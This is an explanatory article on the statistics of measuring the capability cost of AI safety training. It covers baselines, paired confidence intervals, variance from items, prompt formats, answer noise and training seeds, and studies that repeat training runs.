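# Measuring uncertainty in the capability cost of safety training

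## What a capability-cost comparison claims

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it further on smaller, more selective data. This phase, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. It includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests and avoid harmful answers. Safety training can also unintentionally change how well the model does at mathematics, coding or reading. The *capability cost* of safety training is the baseline's score on a capability test minus the safety-trained model's score, where the baseline is a version of the model without the safety training. Many papers call this cost the alignment tax or the safety tax. The *score change* is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so a loss is negative.

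Developers have three main methods of safety training and often apply them one after another. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses, such as a polite refusal to help build a bomb. In preference training, people or another model judge which of two responses is better, and the training makes the better one more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used version. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a program or a second model grades them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also use these methods to teach reasoning and instruction following, so it can be hard to say where the safety training starts and stops.

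### Where the idea came from

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic examined whether an aligned model, by which they meant a helpful, honest and harmless one, would be weaker than the raw model. Instead of training the aligned model, they mostly used a prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. They ran capability tests with and without the prompt and compared the scores. On two Python coding tests, the prompt lowered the small models' scores but raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. But the formatting of the Lambada questions, which has nothing to do with alignment, changed the scores far more than the prompt did.

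Three months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measured a tax from actual training. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by hired labelers, trained a second model to predict which responses the labelers would rank higher, and used RL to push the first model toward responses that the second scored highly. The resulting model scored below GPT-3 on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and translation from French. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RL reduced the drop on all of these tests and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though gaps remained on the others. The researchers cared about this because a technique with a high tax might have no users.

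The "alignment tax" of 2022 is largely the capability lost when a model was taught to follow instructions. The experiment hardly tested safety training, since its training data put helpfulness to the user first even when a request was potentially harmful.

Later writers applied the term to safety, and some gave it a stronger meaning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" bring, but researchers ought to measure whether the loss occurs rather than assume it by definition. A newer survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), seems more accurate. It describes the loss as appearing under particular training and evaluation protocols, and it recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that one must fall.

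### Three baselines

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the pretrained model as the baseline in its formula. This counts everything after pretraining as safety training, which is usually inaccurate. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of whether training on text about well-behaved AI systems makes a model behave better, used an openly available post-training mixture of 2.15 million conversations, of which about 150,000 concern safety. Its preference data held 270,000 pairs, of which 26,000 concern safety. Comparing the finished model with the pretrained one would attribute the effects of the other nine-tenths of the data to safety training, or would miss a real capability cost if the chat and mathematics data raised the scores. Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on "Instruct" models, which had already been through post-training,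 rather than on the pretrained models their formula uses as the baseline.

A narrower comparison uses the checkpoint (a saved set of model weights) from just before safety training. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the tax on reasoning models this way, attribute the whole drop to the safety training, and count any gain as zero. Counting gains as zero is harmless for true performance, but for measured scores it turns noise into an apparent tax. If safety training had no effect and the measured difference had a typical error of 2 points, about half of all measurements would show a loss, the rest would count as zero, and the average tax would be 0.8 points.

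The measured capability cost of safety training can depend heavily on the baseline. In a table in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning the reasoning model s1.1-7B on the safety dataset STAR-1 lowered its average over four reasoning tests from 57.8 to 40.7 percent, a capability cost of 17.1 points. The table also lists a general chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 40.2 percent, half a point below the safety-trained model. On the mathematics test MATH500, the safety-trained model scored 27.1 points below s1.1-7B but 35.1 points above Qwen. The Qwen comparison is not a sound way to judge the safety data, because s1.1-7B had also had reasoning training that Qwen lacked. But a reader who sees only the word "baseline" cannot tell which kind of comparison was made.

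Sometimes no checkpoint comes after all the other training and before any safety training, because safety examples are mixed with other data in more than one stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, apply SFT, DPO and RL in turn, and that the Instruct version's SFT starts from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint. *Alignment Pretraining* used an Olmo-style mixture in which both the SFT data and the DPO data contain safety examples along with many other kinds.

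The safety-trained model has also had more training than its earlier checkpoint, and more training of any kind can shift scores. For example, a checkpoint might score 70, then 67 after a thousand more steps on general data, or 66 after a thousand more steps on safety data. The capability cost is 4 points if the safety-trained model is compared with the earlier checkpoint, but 1 point if it is compared with a control trained for the same number of steps on general data.

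Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, built a pair of this kind from the pretrained model Qwen3-8B-Base. Both models trained on the same 60,000 multilingual instruction examples. One also got 20,000 instructions unrelated to safety, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples. (They measured how often a judge model rated one response more helpful than the other, but the same design would also work for test scores.) Yoon and colleagues give two reasons why such controls are rare. Training large models both with and without safety data is prohibitively expensive, and developers keep their safety data private, so an outsider cannot build a counterpart that differs only in that data.

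The control is the best of these baselines for a claim specifically about safety data, but the comparison still needs careful interpretation. In the pair from Qwen3-8B-Base, safety examples replaced ordinary instructions, so the difference between the models includes whatever the control learned from those instructions. One part of *SAVeR²* avoids this substitution by comparing, at each training step, a joint update on safety and reasoning with the reasoning update alone. A control is also a second training run, and its own random choices can affect the measured difference.

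### Which models and which questions

Suppose a team has chosen its baseline and measures a capability cost of 4 points. A company about to release the safety-trained model wants to know the cost for that checkpoint. A developer choosing a safety method for next year's models wants to know the cost of the *training recipe* (the data, objective and settings). Another run of the same recipe would produce a somewhat different model because it would use a different training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data. A recipe with no capability cost on average can therefore still produce a checkpoint that is less capable than the baseline.

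The test raises a similar ambiguity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all potential questions similar to those. It also proposes statistical models for estimating generalized accuracy. Evaluators commonly report a single percentage without saying which of the two they mean. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

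Together these distinctions give four possible claims. The table shows which kinds of random variation matter for each. *Answer noise* is the variation in a model's answers to the same question, which arises because models usually pick their words partly at random.

| The claim concerns | This test | All questions like it |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint | Answer noise | Answer noise, choice of questions |
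| The training recipe | Answer noise, training seed | Answer noise, choice of questions, training seed |

If the models answer without any randomness, a claim about two checkpoints on one test, such as that one got eight fewer questions right, has no statistical uncertainty. A claim about a training recipe and a whole class of questions needs several training runs as well as many questions. Similarly, prompt wording and the scorer are fixed conditions if the claim is only about that wording and that scorer, but they are sources of uncertainty if the claim is broader.

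Published error bars cover different sources of variation but would look the same on a chart, so readers have to check the details of each paper. The error bars in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cover variation across prompts or questions but, according to its appendix, leave out errors by the judge model and variation across training seeds. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the error bars on misbehaviour rates reflect variation across eight phrasings of the prompt.

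### A worked example

Suppose a test has 200 questions, each scored right or wrong. The baseline gets 150 right (75 percent) and the safety-trained model gets 142 right (71 percent), so the measured capability cost is 4 percentage points. This is an estimate of the cost across all questions of this kind, and its uncertainty is how far off it might be.

The *standard error* is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a share *p* of right answers on *n* independent questions. This is 3.06 points for the baseline and 3.21 for the safety-trained model. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.06² + 3.21²), or 4.44 points. A *95 percent confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. If the method's assumptions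 hold, intervals built this way contain the true value 95 times in 100. Here the interval runs from −4.7 to 12.7 points, so it includes both a sizable gain and a very large loss.

But both models answered the *same* questions, and a *paired comparison* uses this. Suppose both models were right on 132 questions and both wrong on 40, while only the baseline was right on 18 and only the safety-trained model on 10. Each question gets a difference of +1 if only the baseline was right, −1 if only the safety-trained model was, and 0 otherwise. The differences average 8/200, the same 4 points. Their standard deviation is 0.373, and dividing by √200 gives a standard error of 2.64 points. The interval now runs from −1.2 to 9.2, two-fifths narrower than before, without any additional questions. Pairing helps because the two models tend to miss the same questions, and this overlap is probably greater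 than for most pairs of models because one was trained from the other.

A *bootstrap* gives nearly the same interval without the formula. A computer draws 200 questions at random from the 200, putting each one back before the next draw, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both models' results on every question drawn, recalculates the cost, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the recalculated costs is the interval. *SymbolicArena* (2026), a test of systems that search for formulas in data, provides a clear example. It draws 1,000 samples of 50 tasks, uses the same samples for every system, and holds all recorded outputs fixed. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or statistics.

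With either method, the interval accounts for the choice of questions. It also includes answer noise, because each score rests on one randomly generated answer. NIST points out that this interval is too wide for a claim about benchmark accuracy, which treats the questions as fixed. It is probably too narrow for a claim about the recipe, because with one training run on each side, neither a formula nor resampling questions can show how much another run would have differed.

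### No significant drop

Researchers call a difference statistically significant at the 5 percent level when the 95 percent interval excludes zero. The paired interval in the example includes zero, so a paper could truthfully report "no significant drop in capability". But the same interval includes a drop of 9 points, and the best single estimate is a drop of 4. Miller gives a fictional comparison on HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 questions, where the difference is −3.1 points and the interval runs from −7.2 to +1.0. That difference isn't significant either, but the interval includes a loss of 7 points.

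A short test can miss a real drop in capability, so treating a non-significant result as evidence of no drop would favor developers who use short tests. To support a claim of no meaningful drop, a team has to say how large a drop would matter and then show that the data exclude a drop of that size. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) set out to do this with a margin of 5 points fixed in advance. Excluding a small drop can take many questions. In the worked example, an interval of plus or minus 2 points would need about 1,340 questions instead of 200, assuming the models disagreed at the same rate.

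Adding test questions does not always show whether a training recipe causes a loss. *Alignment Pretraining* compared its models with a control from the same pipeline and found average scores 2 to 4 points lower, which it describes as no "notable safety tax". Some individual scores fell further. The model that read the added texts throughout pretraining dropped from 85 to 74 percent on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, and from 66 to 55 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. On the knowledge test MMLU, where the paper describes scores as largely consistent, two of the three models fell from 53 to 47. The researchers could not afford to repeat the pretraining with other seeds, and they suspect that a reshuffled data order explains part of the change. Calling the loss not notable is a judgement about how much loss is tolerable. Even with a longer test, it would take more training runs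 to determine whether the recipe causes the loss.

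## Theory: how the sources of variation combine

The paired interval in the worked example, from −1.2 to 9.2 points, left out variation from the training seed and from the *prompt format* (the wording and layout of the question). Each source of variation adds a separate term to the variance of the measured score change. The team can shrink a term only by sampling more of its source, whether training runs, prompt formats, answers, or *items* (the individual questions or tasks in a test).

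### Effects that cancel

Suppose both models answer the same items in the same formats. A hard item or a confusing format lowers both scores. If it lowers them equally, subtracting one score from the other removes the effect. Statisticians call such a shared influence a *main effect*.

Safety training can also affect some items more than others. For example, it might make a model refuse a third of the chemistry questions in a test without affecting its algebra answers. This item-to-item variation in the score change is the *method-by-item interaction*, where "method" means the difference in training between the two models. A *method-by-format interaction* is variation in the score change between prompt formats. The safety-trained model might lose 5 points when the prompt requires a single letter and 3 points when it allows an explanation. Subtracting one model's score from the other's does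 not remove these interactions, because they are differences between the models.

Main effects cancel only if both models are tested under the same conditions. If a team tests the safety-trained model but copies the baseline's score from a report that used an easier format, the baseline's advantage from that format looks like a capability cost. If the two models answer different samples of items, chance differences in the difficulty of those samples also remain in the comparison.

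### The variance formula

The *variance* of an error is the square of its standard deviation (SD), which is its typical size. Two rules are enough to combine the sources. The variances of independent errors add up, and averaging over several independent draws divides the variance by the number of draws. For two models with the same items and formats, this gives:

variance of the score change = *T*²/*r* + *I*²/*n* + *F*²/*f* + *A*²/*a* + *B*²/*b*

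*T* is the SD of the true score change across training seeds, and *r* is the number of safety-training runs. *I* is the SD of the method-by-item interaction over *n* items, and *F* is the SD of the method-by-format interaction over *f* formats. *A* and *B* are the SDs of the answer noise in the safety-trained model and the baseline. Their divisors, *a* and *b*, are the total numbers of answers collected from each model, so 1,000 items with three answers each give 3,000. The standard error is the square root of the total.

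The following numbers are invented. A team tests 1,000 items with one training run, one format and one answer per item from each model.

| Source | SD (points) | Divided by | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 1.5 | 1 run | 2.250 |
| Method-by-item interaction | 25 | 1,000 items | 0.625 |
| Method-by-format interaction | 1 | 1 format | 1.000 |
| Answer noise, safety-trained model | 30 | 1,000 answers | 0.900 |
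| Answer noise, baseline | 30 | 1,000 answers | 0.900 |

Items and answers alone give a standard error of √2.425, or 1.56 points, and all the sources together give √5.675, or 2.38 points. The two largest SDs in the table, 25 and 30, contribute less than half of the variance because the team averages across a thousand items but uses only one run and one format. A 95 percent interval that accounts only for items and answers would extend 3.1 points to each side instead of 4.7, and it would contain the true score change only about 80 percent of the time.

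*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) derives a longer formula of the same form for the score of a single model or pipeline, with further terms for the judge model that grades the answers and for combinations such as item and judge. A score change would need a similar term if the judge treats the two models differently, for instance by marking down the safety-trained model's cautious phrasing. That term shrinks as the number of judges grows.

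The short formula also leaves out the interaction between runs and items, which arises because one run may solve items that another misses. Its contribution to the variance shrinks as the number of run-and-item combinations grows. With only one run, it can't be distinguished from the method-by-item interaction, so an estimate of *I* from that run's results already includes it.

The claim determines which terms belong in the sum. If it concerns only the 1,000 items in the test, *I*²/*n* disappears and the standard error falls to 2.25 points. If a team samples *m* items from a fixed test of *N* and makes a claim about the whole test, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the item term as (1 − *m*/*N*)·*S*²/*m*, where *S* is the SD of the per-item differences across all *N* items. This term is zero when the team uses every item.

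The formula also assumes that the formats are a fair sample of the formats the claim is about. Four prompts that differ only in punctuation would give *f* = 4, but they are little evidence of how the models handle other wordings.

### Miller's standard errors

The item and answer terms are the ones that Miller's paper covers. It starts from the *law of total variance*, which splits the variance of a quantity into the variance between groups and the average variance within them. Here each item is a group. A single model's score then has the variance

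(variance of the items' expected scores + average answer-noise variance) / *n*

where an item's expected score is the model's average over many attempts at that item. If the model answers each item *K* times, the second part shrinks by a factor of *K* and the first stays the same. Miller works this out for an invented test whose items range evenly from impossible to certain. One third of the variance comes from the items and two thirds from the answers. Two answers per item reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

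For two models, Miller takes the difference *d* between their scores on each item and computes

paired standard error = √(variance of *d* / *n*)

A team doesn't need to know *I*, *A* and *B* to use this, because the spread of the observed differences already includes all three. In the invented example, that spread is √(25² + 30² + 30²), or 49 points, and dividing it by √1,000 gives the same 1.56. Miller gives an equivalent formula that needs only summary figures: √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' separate standard errors and the correlation is between their item scores. In the earlier 200-question example, the correlation was 0.65, which is why pairing reduced the standard error from 4.44 to 2.64 points.

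Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the law of total variance to the paired differences. Wang calls the variance between items "data noise" and the variance within items "prediction noise". Separating them helps when planning a test, because repeated answers can reduce only the prediction noise.

Miller advises against lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, to remove answer noise with less computation. Suppose the model's chance of being right on a true-or-false test varies evenly from 0 to 1 across items. At a temperature of zero, the model is always right on items where that chance was above one half and always wrong on the rest. The answer noise vanishes, but the variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single answer is still 1/4, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it.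 Reading the probability that the model assigns to the right answer removes the noise without this side effect, but it works only for tests where the model answers without reasoning first.

Miller also uses the variance to calculate the required sample size. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true change at the 5 percent significance level requires a standard error no larger than the change divided by 2.8. With no answer noise and a moderate correlation between the models, detecting a change of 3 points takes about 969 items. Miller's formula is for paired comparisons, since it subtracts the covariance between the two models' scores, though Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, mistakenly describes it as unpaired.

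Kotawala correctly points out an easy mistake in choosing a sample size. Some common calculators base the size on the variance of one model's score, and a planner may try to adjust for pairing by multiplying the result by one minus the correlation. For two models that score 65 and 60 percent with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 items, about half of the 1,028 that the comparison needs.

### Items that come in groups

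The formulas so far treat items as independent draws. But DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several of them. Miller's *clustered standard error* accounts for this dependence. For every pair of items from the same passage, it multiplies one item's deviation from the average difference by the other's. It adds these products to the sum of squared deviations, takes the square root and divides by *n*. If items in a group tend to deviate in the same direction, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If their deviations are unrelated, the products sum to roughly zero and the standard error changes little.

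The adjustment can be large. For one model's score on DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without. The test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and by this measure it was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics problems in several languages, clustering raised the standard error by a factor of 1.9. On another reading test, RACE-H, the difference was only 10 percent.

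These figures are for single scores. In a paired comparison, the difficulty of a passage cancels along with the other main effects, so grouping matters only if scores on the questions in a group tend to change together. Safety training might well cause this, because a model that has learned to avoid a topic may do worse on every question about it. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions. The test was too small to detect four of the gaps reliably when the analysis treated the questions as independent, and six when it grouped them into their 14 subjects.

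### Why more items cannot reduce seed variance

A language model makes independent random choices for each answer, so the resulting errors average out over a long test. Errors from the training seed do not, because one seed produces a single set of weights that answers every item. If an unlucky seed made the model 1.5 points worse at mathematics in general, it will be 1.5 points worse whether the test has a thousand problems or a million. Wang notes that dividing the noise by the number of items is valid only when a seed acts independently on each item, which is true of the seeds used to generate answers but not of training seeds.

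In the invented example, raising the number of items from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the standard error due to items and answers from 1.56 to 0.49 points, but the full standard error falls only from 2.38 to 1.87. An interval based on items and answers alone would therefore contain the true score change 39 percent of the time, down from 80 percent with the shorter test. Messing similarly argues that an interval that leaves out prompt and judge choices becomes less reliable as the test grows.

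Even with unlimited items, using one seed and one format would leave a standard error of 1.80 points. A real capability cost of 4 points would then reach statistical significance only about 60 percent of the time.

A training run is, in effect, a cluster that contains every item. With only one run, the clustered formula always gives a standard error of zero, however much results vary between seeds, because the deviations from an average sum to zero.

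*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) distinguishes sampling error from variation between training runs on a 1,000-item test. The sampling error, which reflects which items the test happens to include, was 3.4 points, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, report the two kinds of uncertainty in separate intervals, neither of which covers both. They trained two small models three times each and found a difference of −0.09 points on chrF++, a 100-point measure of how closely generated text matches a reference. Resampling the items while holding the trained models fixed gave an interval from −0.50 to 0.31. Comparing the runs while holding the items fixed gave an interval from −2.12 to 1.93, which is five times as wide.

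More items do reduce part of the variation that a team observes between runs, because each run's score also contains answer noise. On the invented 1,000-item test, a true SD of 1.5 points between seeds would appear as an observed SD of about 1.77. If the team added this observed variation to the answer-noise term for the safety-trained model, it would count the noise twice.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, proves that the inflation occurs even in models that answer without randomness. Different runs miss different items, and on a finite test these differences do not fully average out. To correct for this, Jordan takes the variance of the overall score across runs, subtracts the variance that would arise if each item's result varied independently from run to run, and multiplies the result by *n*/(*n* − 1).

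The correction can change the conclusion. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller version, the correction reduced the SD between runs from 0.80 points to 0.21, so a longer test would have removed most of the apparent seed variation. For the larger version, whose training was unstable, the SD fell only from 2.24 to 2.08. Jordan's image classifiers behaved like the smaller version. A raw spread between runs is therefore weak evidence that some runs produced better models, unless the test is long or the analyst makes this correction.

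### When the baseline's own seed counts

The formula includes seed variance only for the safety-trained model. This is correct when every safety-training run starts from the baseline checkpoint and the claim is about safety training applied to that checkpoint. Training the baseline also involved chance, but the checkpoint is now fixed.

When the baseline is a separately trained control, the sum also includes the control's seed variance divided by the number of control runs. If the control in the invented example also has a seed SD of 1.5 points, one run of each gives a standard error of 2.82 points instead of 2.38. The seed variance then depends on how a team divides its runs. Three safety-trained models and three controls contribute a variance of 1.5, while five safety-trained models and one control contribute 2.7, five-sixths of which comes from the single control.

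Claims about next year's models are harder to support. Some starting checkpoints may lose more capability from safety training than others, and repeated runs from one checkpoint cannot show this. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats its last training stage with different seeds from one shared starting point, and notes that the results do not measure variation across the full training process.

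*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) gives the general formula for runs that share something. Its example is a team that tunes the training settings once and then trains *k* times with them. If *V* is the variance of one run's score and *ρ* is the correlation between runs, the average of the runs has the variance

*V*/*k* + *ρV*(*k* − 1)/*k*

The first part shrinks as the team adds runs, but the second grows toward *ρV*. With an SD of 1.5 points and a hypothetical correlation of 0.4, the mean of five runs has a standard error of 1.08 points, compared with 0.67 if the runs were independent. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would be 0.95 points. A shared starting checkpoint has the same effect when the claim extends to other checkpoints.

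### Spending a fixed budget

The next table shows several variations of the invented example. In each one, the baseline answers the same items in the same formats as the safety-trained model and gives the same number of answers.

| Design | Training runs | Answers per model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 1 | 1,000 | 2.38 |
| Four formats, each used for a quarter of the items | 1 | 1,000 | 2.22 |
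| Four answers per item | 1 | 4,000 | 2.08 |
| Four times as many items | 1 | 4,000 | 1.96 |
| Every item in four formats | 1 | 4,000 | 1.89 |
| Four runs, all in one format | 4 | 4,000 | 1.62 |
| Four runs, each in a different format | 4 | 4,000 | 1.37 |

Spreading the formats over the items requires no extra answers, so a team whose claim extends beyond one format has little reason not to. Giving each run its own format is also efficient, but the team then cannot tell how much of the variation came from the seeds and how much from the formats.

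Repeating the same questions is the least effective way to use 4,000 answers. A new item reduces answer noise as much as a repeated one and also reduces the item term. Repeats make sense when a test has run out of items or when new items are expensive to write. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* finds the same for ordinary answer noise, which depends only on the total number of calls to the model. The measure it studies also contains a quadratic noise term that repeats reduce, so the best split between new items and repeats for that measure depends on the size of each component.

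Messing tested such choices on MMLU by simulating different ways to allocate the same number of model calls. One plan asked every question three times in a single format. Another added questions until none were left, then added prompt variants. The first plan had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the second at every budget.

Training runs usually cost much more than answers, so a fair comparison has to include both costs. Suppose one run costs as much as having a model answer all 1,000 items ten times, and the team's total budget is equal to the cost of answering all the items 42 times. The team uses four formats throughout and divides the answers evenly among the runs.

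| Training runs | Answers per item from each model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 11 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.80 |

Three runs are best here. In general, the number of runs and the number of answers per item should each be proportional to the square root of the ratio of its variance to its price. The variance is 2.25 for runs and 1.8 for answers, and the price is 10 for a run and 2 for one more answer per item from both models. The rule therefore gives two answers per item for each run, which matches the third row.

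The result depends heavily on the seed SD. If it were 0.5 points instead of 1.5, one run would give a standard error of 1.11 and two runs 1.08, so retraining would hardly be worthwhile. If a training run took as much compute as thousands of passes through the test, as it can for a large model, the team might be able to do only one run and would have to limit its claim to that checkpoint.

### Estimating seed variance from a few runs

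A team needs to know its seed SD to choose between these designs, but a few runs estimate it very poorly. Pant and colleagues point out that with three runs, the 95 percent interval for the true SD is 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed SD. A team that measured an SD of 1.5 points could not rule out a true SD of 0.8 or 9 points.

The next table gives this range for other numbers of runs. Its last column gives the multiplier that should replace 1.96 in a confidence interval when the SD is estimated from the runs themselves. These multipliers come from Student's *t* distribution, which accounts for the chance that a few runs happened to land close together.

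| Runs | True SD as a multiple of the observed SD | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.78 |
| 8 | 0.66 to 2.0 | 2.36 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 2.09 |

With three runs and an observed SD of 1.5, the average score change has an interval of plus or minus 3.7 points from the runs alone. Using a multiplier of 1.96 would give 1.7, which is far too narrow. A longer test helps only by removing item and answer noise from each run's score. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) finds the same limit in cross-validation, which repeatedly splits a dataset into training and test parts. The number of independent seeds ultimately limits the precision of the variance estimate, however many splits a team makes for each seed.

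The ranges in the table assume that scores are normally distributed across seeds. According to Minitab's *Methods and formulas for 1 Variance*, the method used to calculate them is inaccurate for other distributions, even in very large samples. Scores from training runs can be far from normally distributed, because most runs may score about the same while an occasional one fails. Pant and colleagues had one run whose error on held-out data suddenly jumped to almost five times its previous best. Three similar scores do little to rule out a failure that happens once in twenty runs.

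One remedy is to pool runs from several recipes. Four recipes with three runs each would narrow the range to between 0.68 and 1.9 times the pooled SD, about the same as nine runs of a single recipe would give. This works only if the recipes are equally variable, which is doubtful when one trains less stably than the rest. Pooling several tests of the same three models helps much less, because a seed that harms one skill may harm the others too.

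## Experiments that repeat the training

The only direct way to measure seed variation is to train with the same recipe several times, changing only the seed. The largest recent experiments of this kind measured how often models refuse harmful requests, not how well they solve problems. They are still relevant to capability cost because they show at which stage of training models from the same recipe start to differ.

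### Harmfulness after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how reliably researchers can measure this effect. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two public sets of everyday instructions that contained no safety questions. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Each run made five passes through the data, or *epochs*, and saved a checkpoint after each. The team used five seeds per setting and produced 150 checkpoints, including some from models trained on self-generated answers. They then gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that a judge model classed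 as fulfilled.

Fine-tuning on the public data raised the harmfulness score substantially for both models and both datasets, but how much it rose depended on the seed. Scores varied most for the Llama model after four epochs on the Dolly dataset, where one seed gave 0.73 and another gave 0.82.

Some of that 9-point range is probably answer noise, since the models picked their words partly at random. With 440 requests, answer noise at this level has an SD of at most 2 points, so it alone would typically make five scores span less than 5 points. The seeds probably explain much of the rest. But this was the widest range among at least twenty combinations of model, data and epoch, so the typical range was narrower.

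A team that trained with a single seed would still have noticed that harmfulness rose, but it could easily have been wrong about smaller effects. For the Llama models, a higher temperature raised the harmfulness score on average, though the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a single run might have shown a decrease.

### Chance in pretraining and in post-training

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, varied the pretraining and post-training seeds separately. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, it includes three one-billion-parameter models that differ only in the pretraining seed. They gave each of these 75 models the same post-training twice, including safety examples, with seeds that changed only the order of the examples. Each of the 150 post-trained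 models wrote 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals. A judge model labelled which responses were refusals.

The next table divides up the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run, same data | 32% | 16% to 59% |
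| Post-training seed, same pretrained model | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are too wide to show whether the data or the pretraining run matters more, but chance clearly matters. In the judge's scores, a single model typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.44 points, and the dataset averages had an SD of only 3.5 points. Comparisons using one model from each of two datasets ranked the datasets in the opposite order from their six-model averages 23.4 percent of the time. Testing three pretrained models per dataset would reduce the typical error to 1.99 points.

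A team that repeats only the post-training would miss most of this chance variation. Post-training seeds account for 19 of the 51 percentage points that are not due to the data, or a little over a third. If the same proportion holds for the judge's raw scores, the SD is about 2.1 points across post-training seeds and 2.7 across pretraining runs. Some of the pretraining run's effect cancels in a capability cost, because the baseline and the safety-trained model come from the same run. The remaining variation is in how much capability each pretrained model loses, which an experiment on refusal alone cannot measure.

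Chang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between two models' non-refusal rates across prompts, correcting for the noise of having only 20 responses per prompt. Two models from the same pretraining run with different post-training seeds had an average correlation of 0.984. The average was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data and 0.779 for models trained on different data. A model's pretraining run is therefore the main influence on which prompts it refuses.

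Post-training seeds explain 19 percent of the variance in the average rate, even though they hardly change which prompts a model refuses. This is because a new post-training seed mostly makes the model a little more or less likely to refuse across all prompts. A correlation ignores such differences in overall level, and a longer test cannot average them out.

These proportions may not apply to capability. Chang and colleagues note that in older collections of models such as MultiBERTs, a new pretraining seed changed task predictions less than a new fine-tuning seed did.

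They also found that the seed does not fully determine the model. They repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, using its original seed. After post-training, models from the original and the two repeats had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds than to the 0.985 for models that shared a run. Graphics processors do not always carry out calculations in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences can grow over a long run. "Seed variation" is therefore shorthand for all the chance in training, and publishing the seed does not guarantee that another team can reproduce the model.

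### Two very different results for capability

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found that a capability score varied widely across seeds. The team fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and trained one of them, a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model, three times.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
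| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

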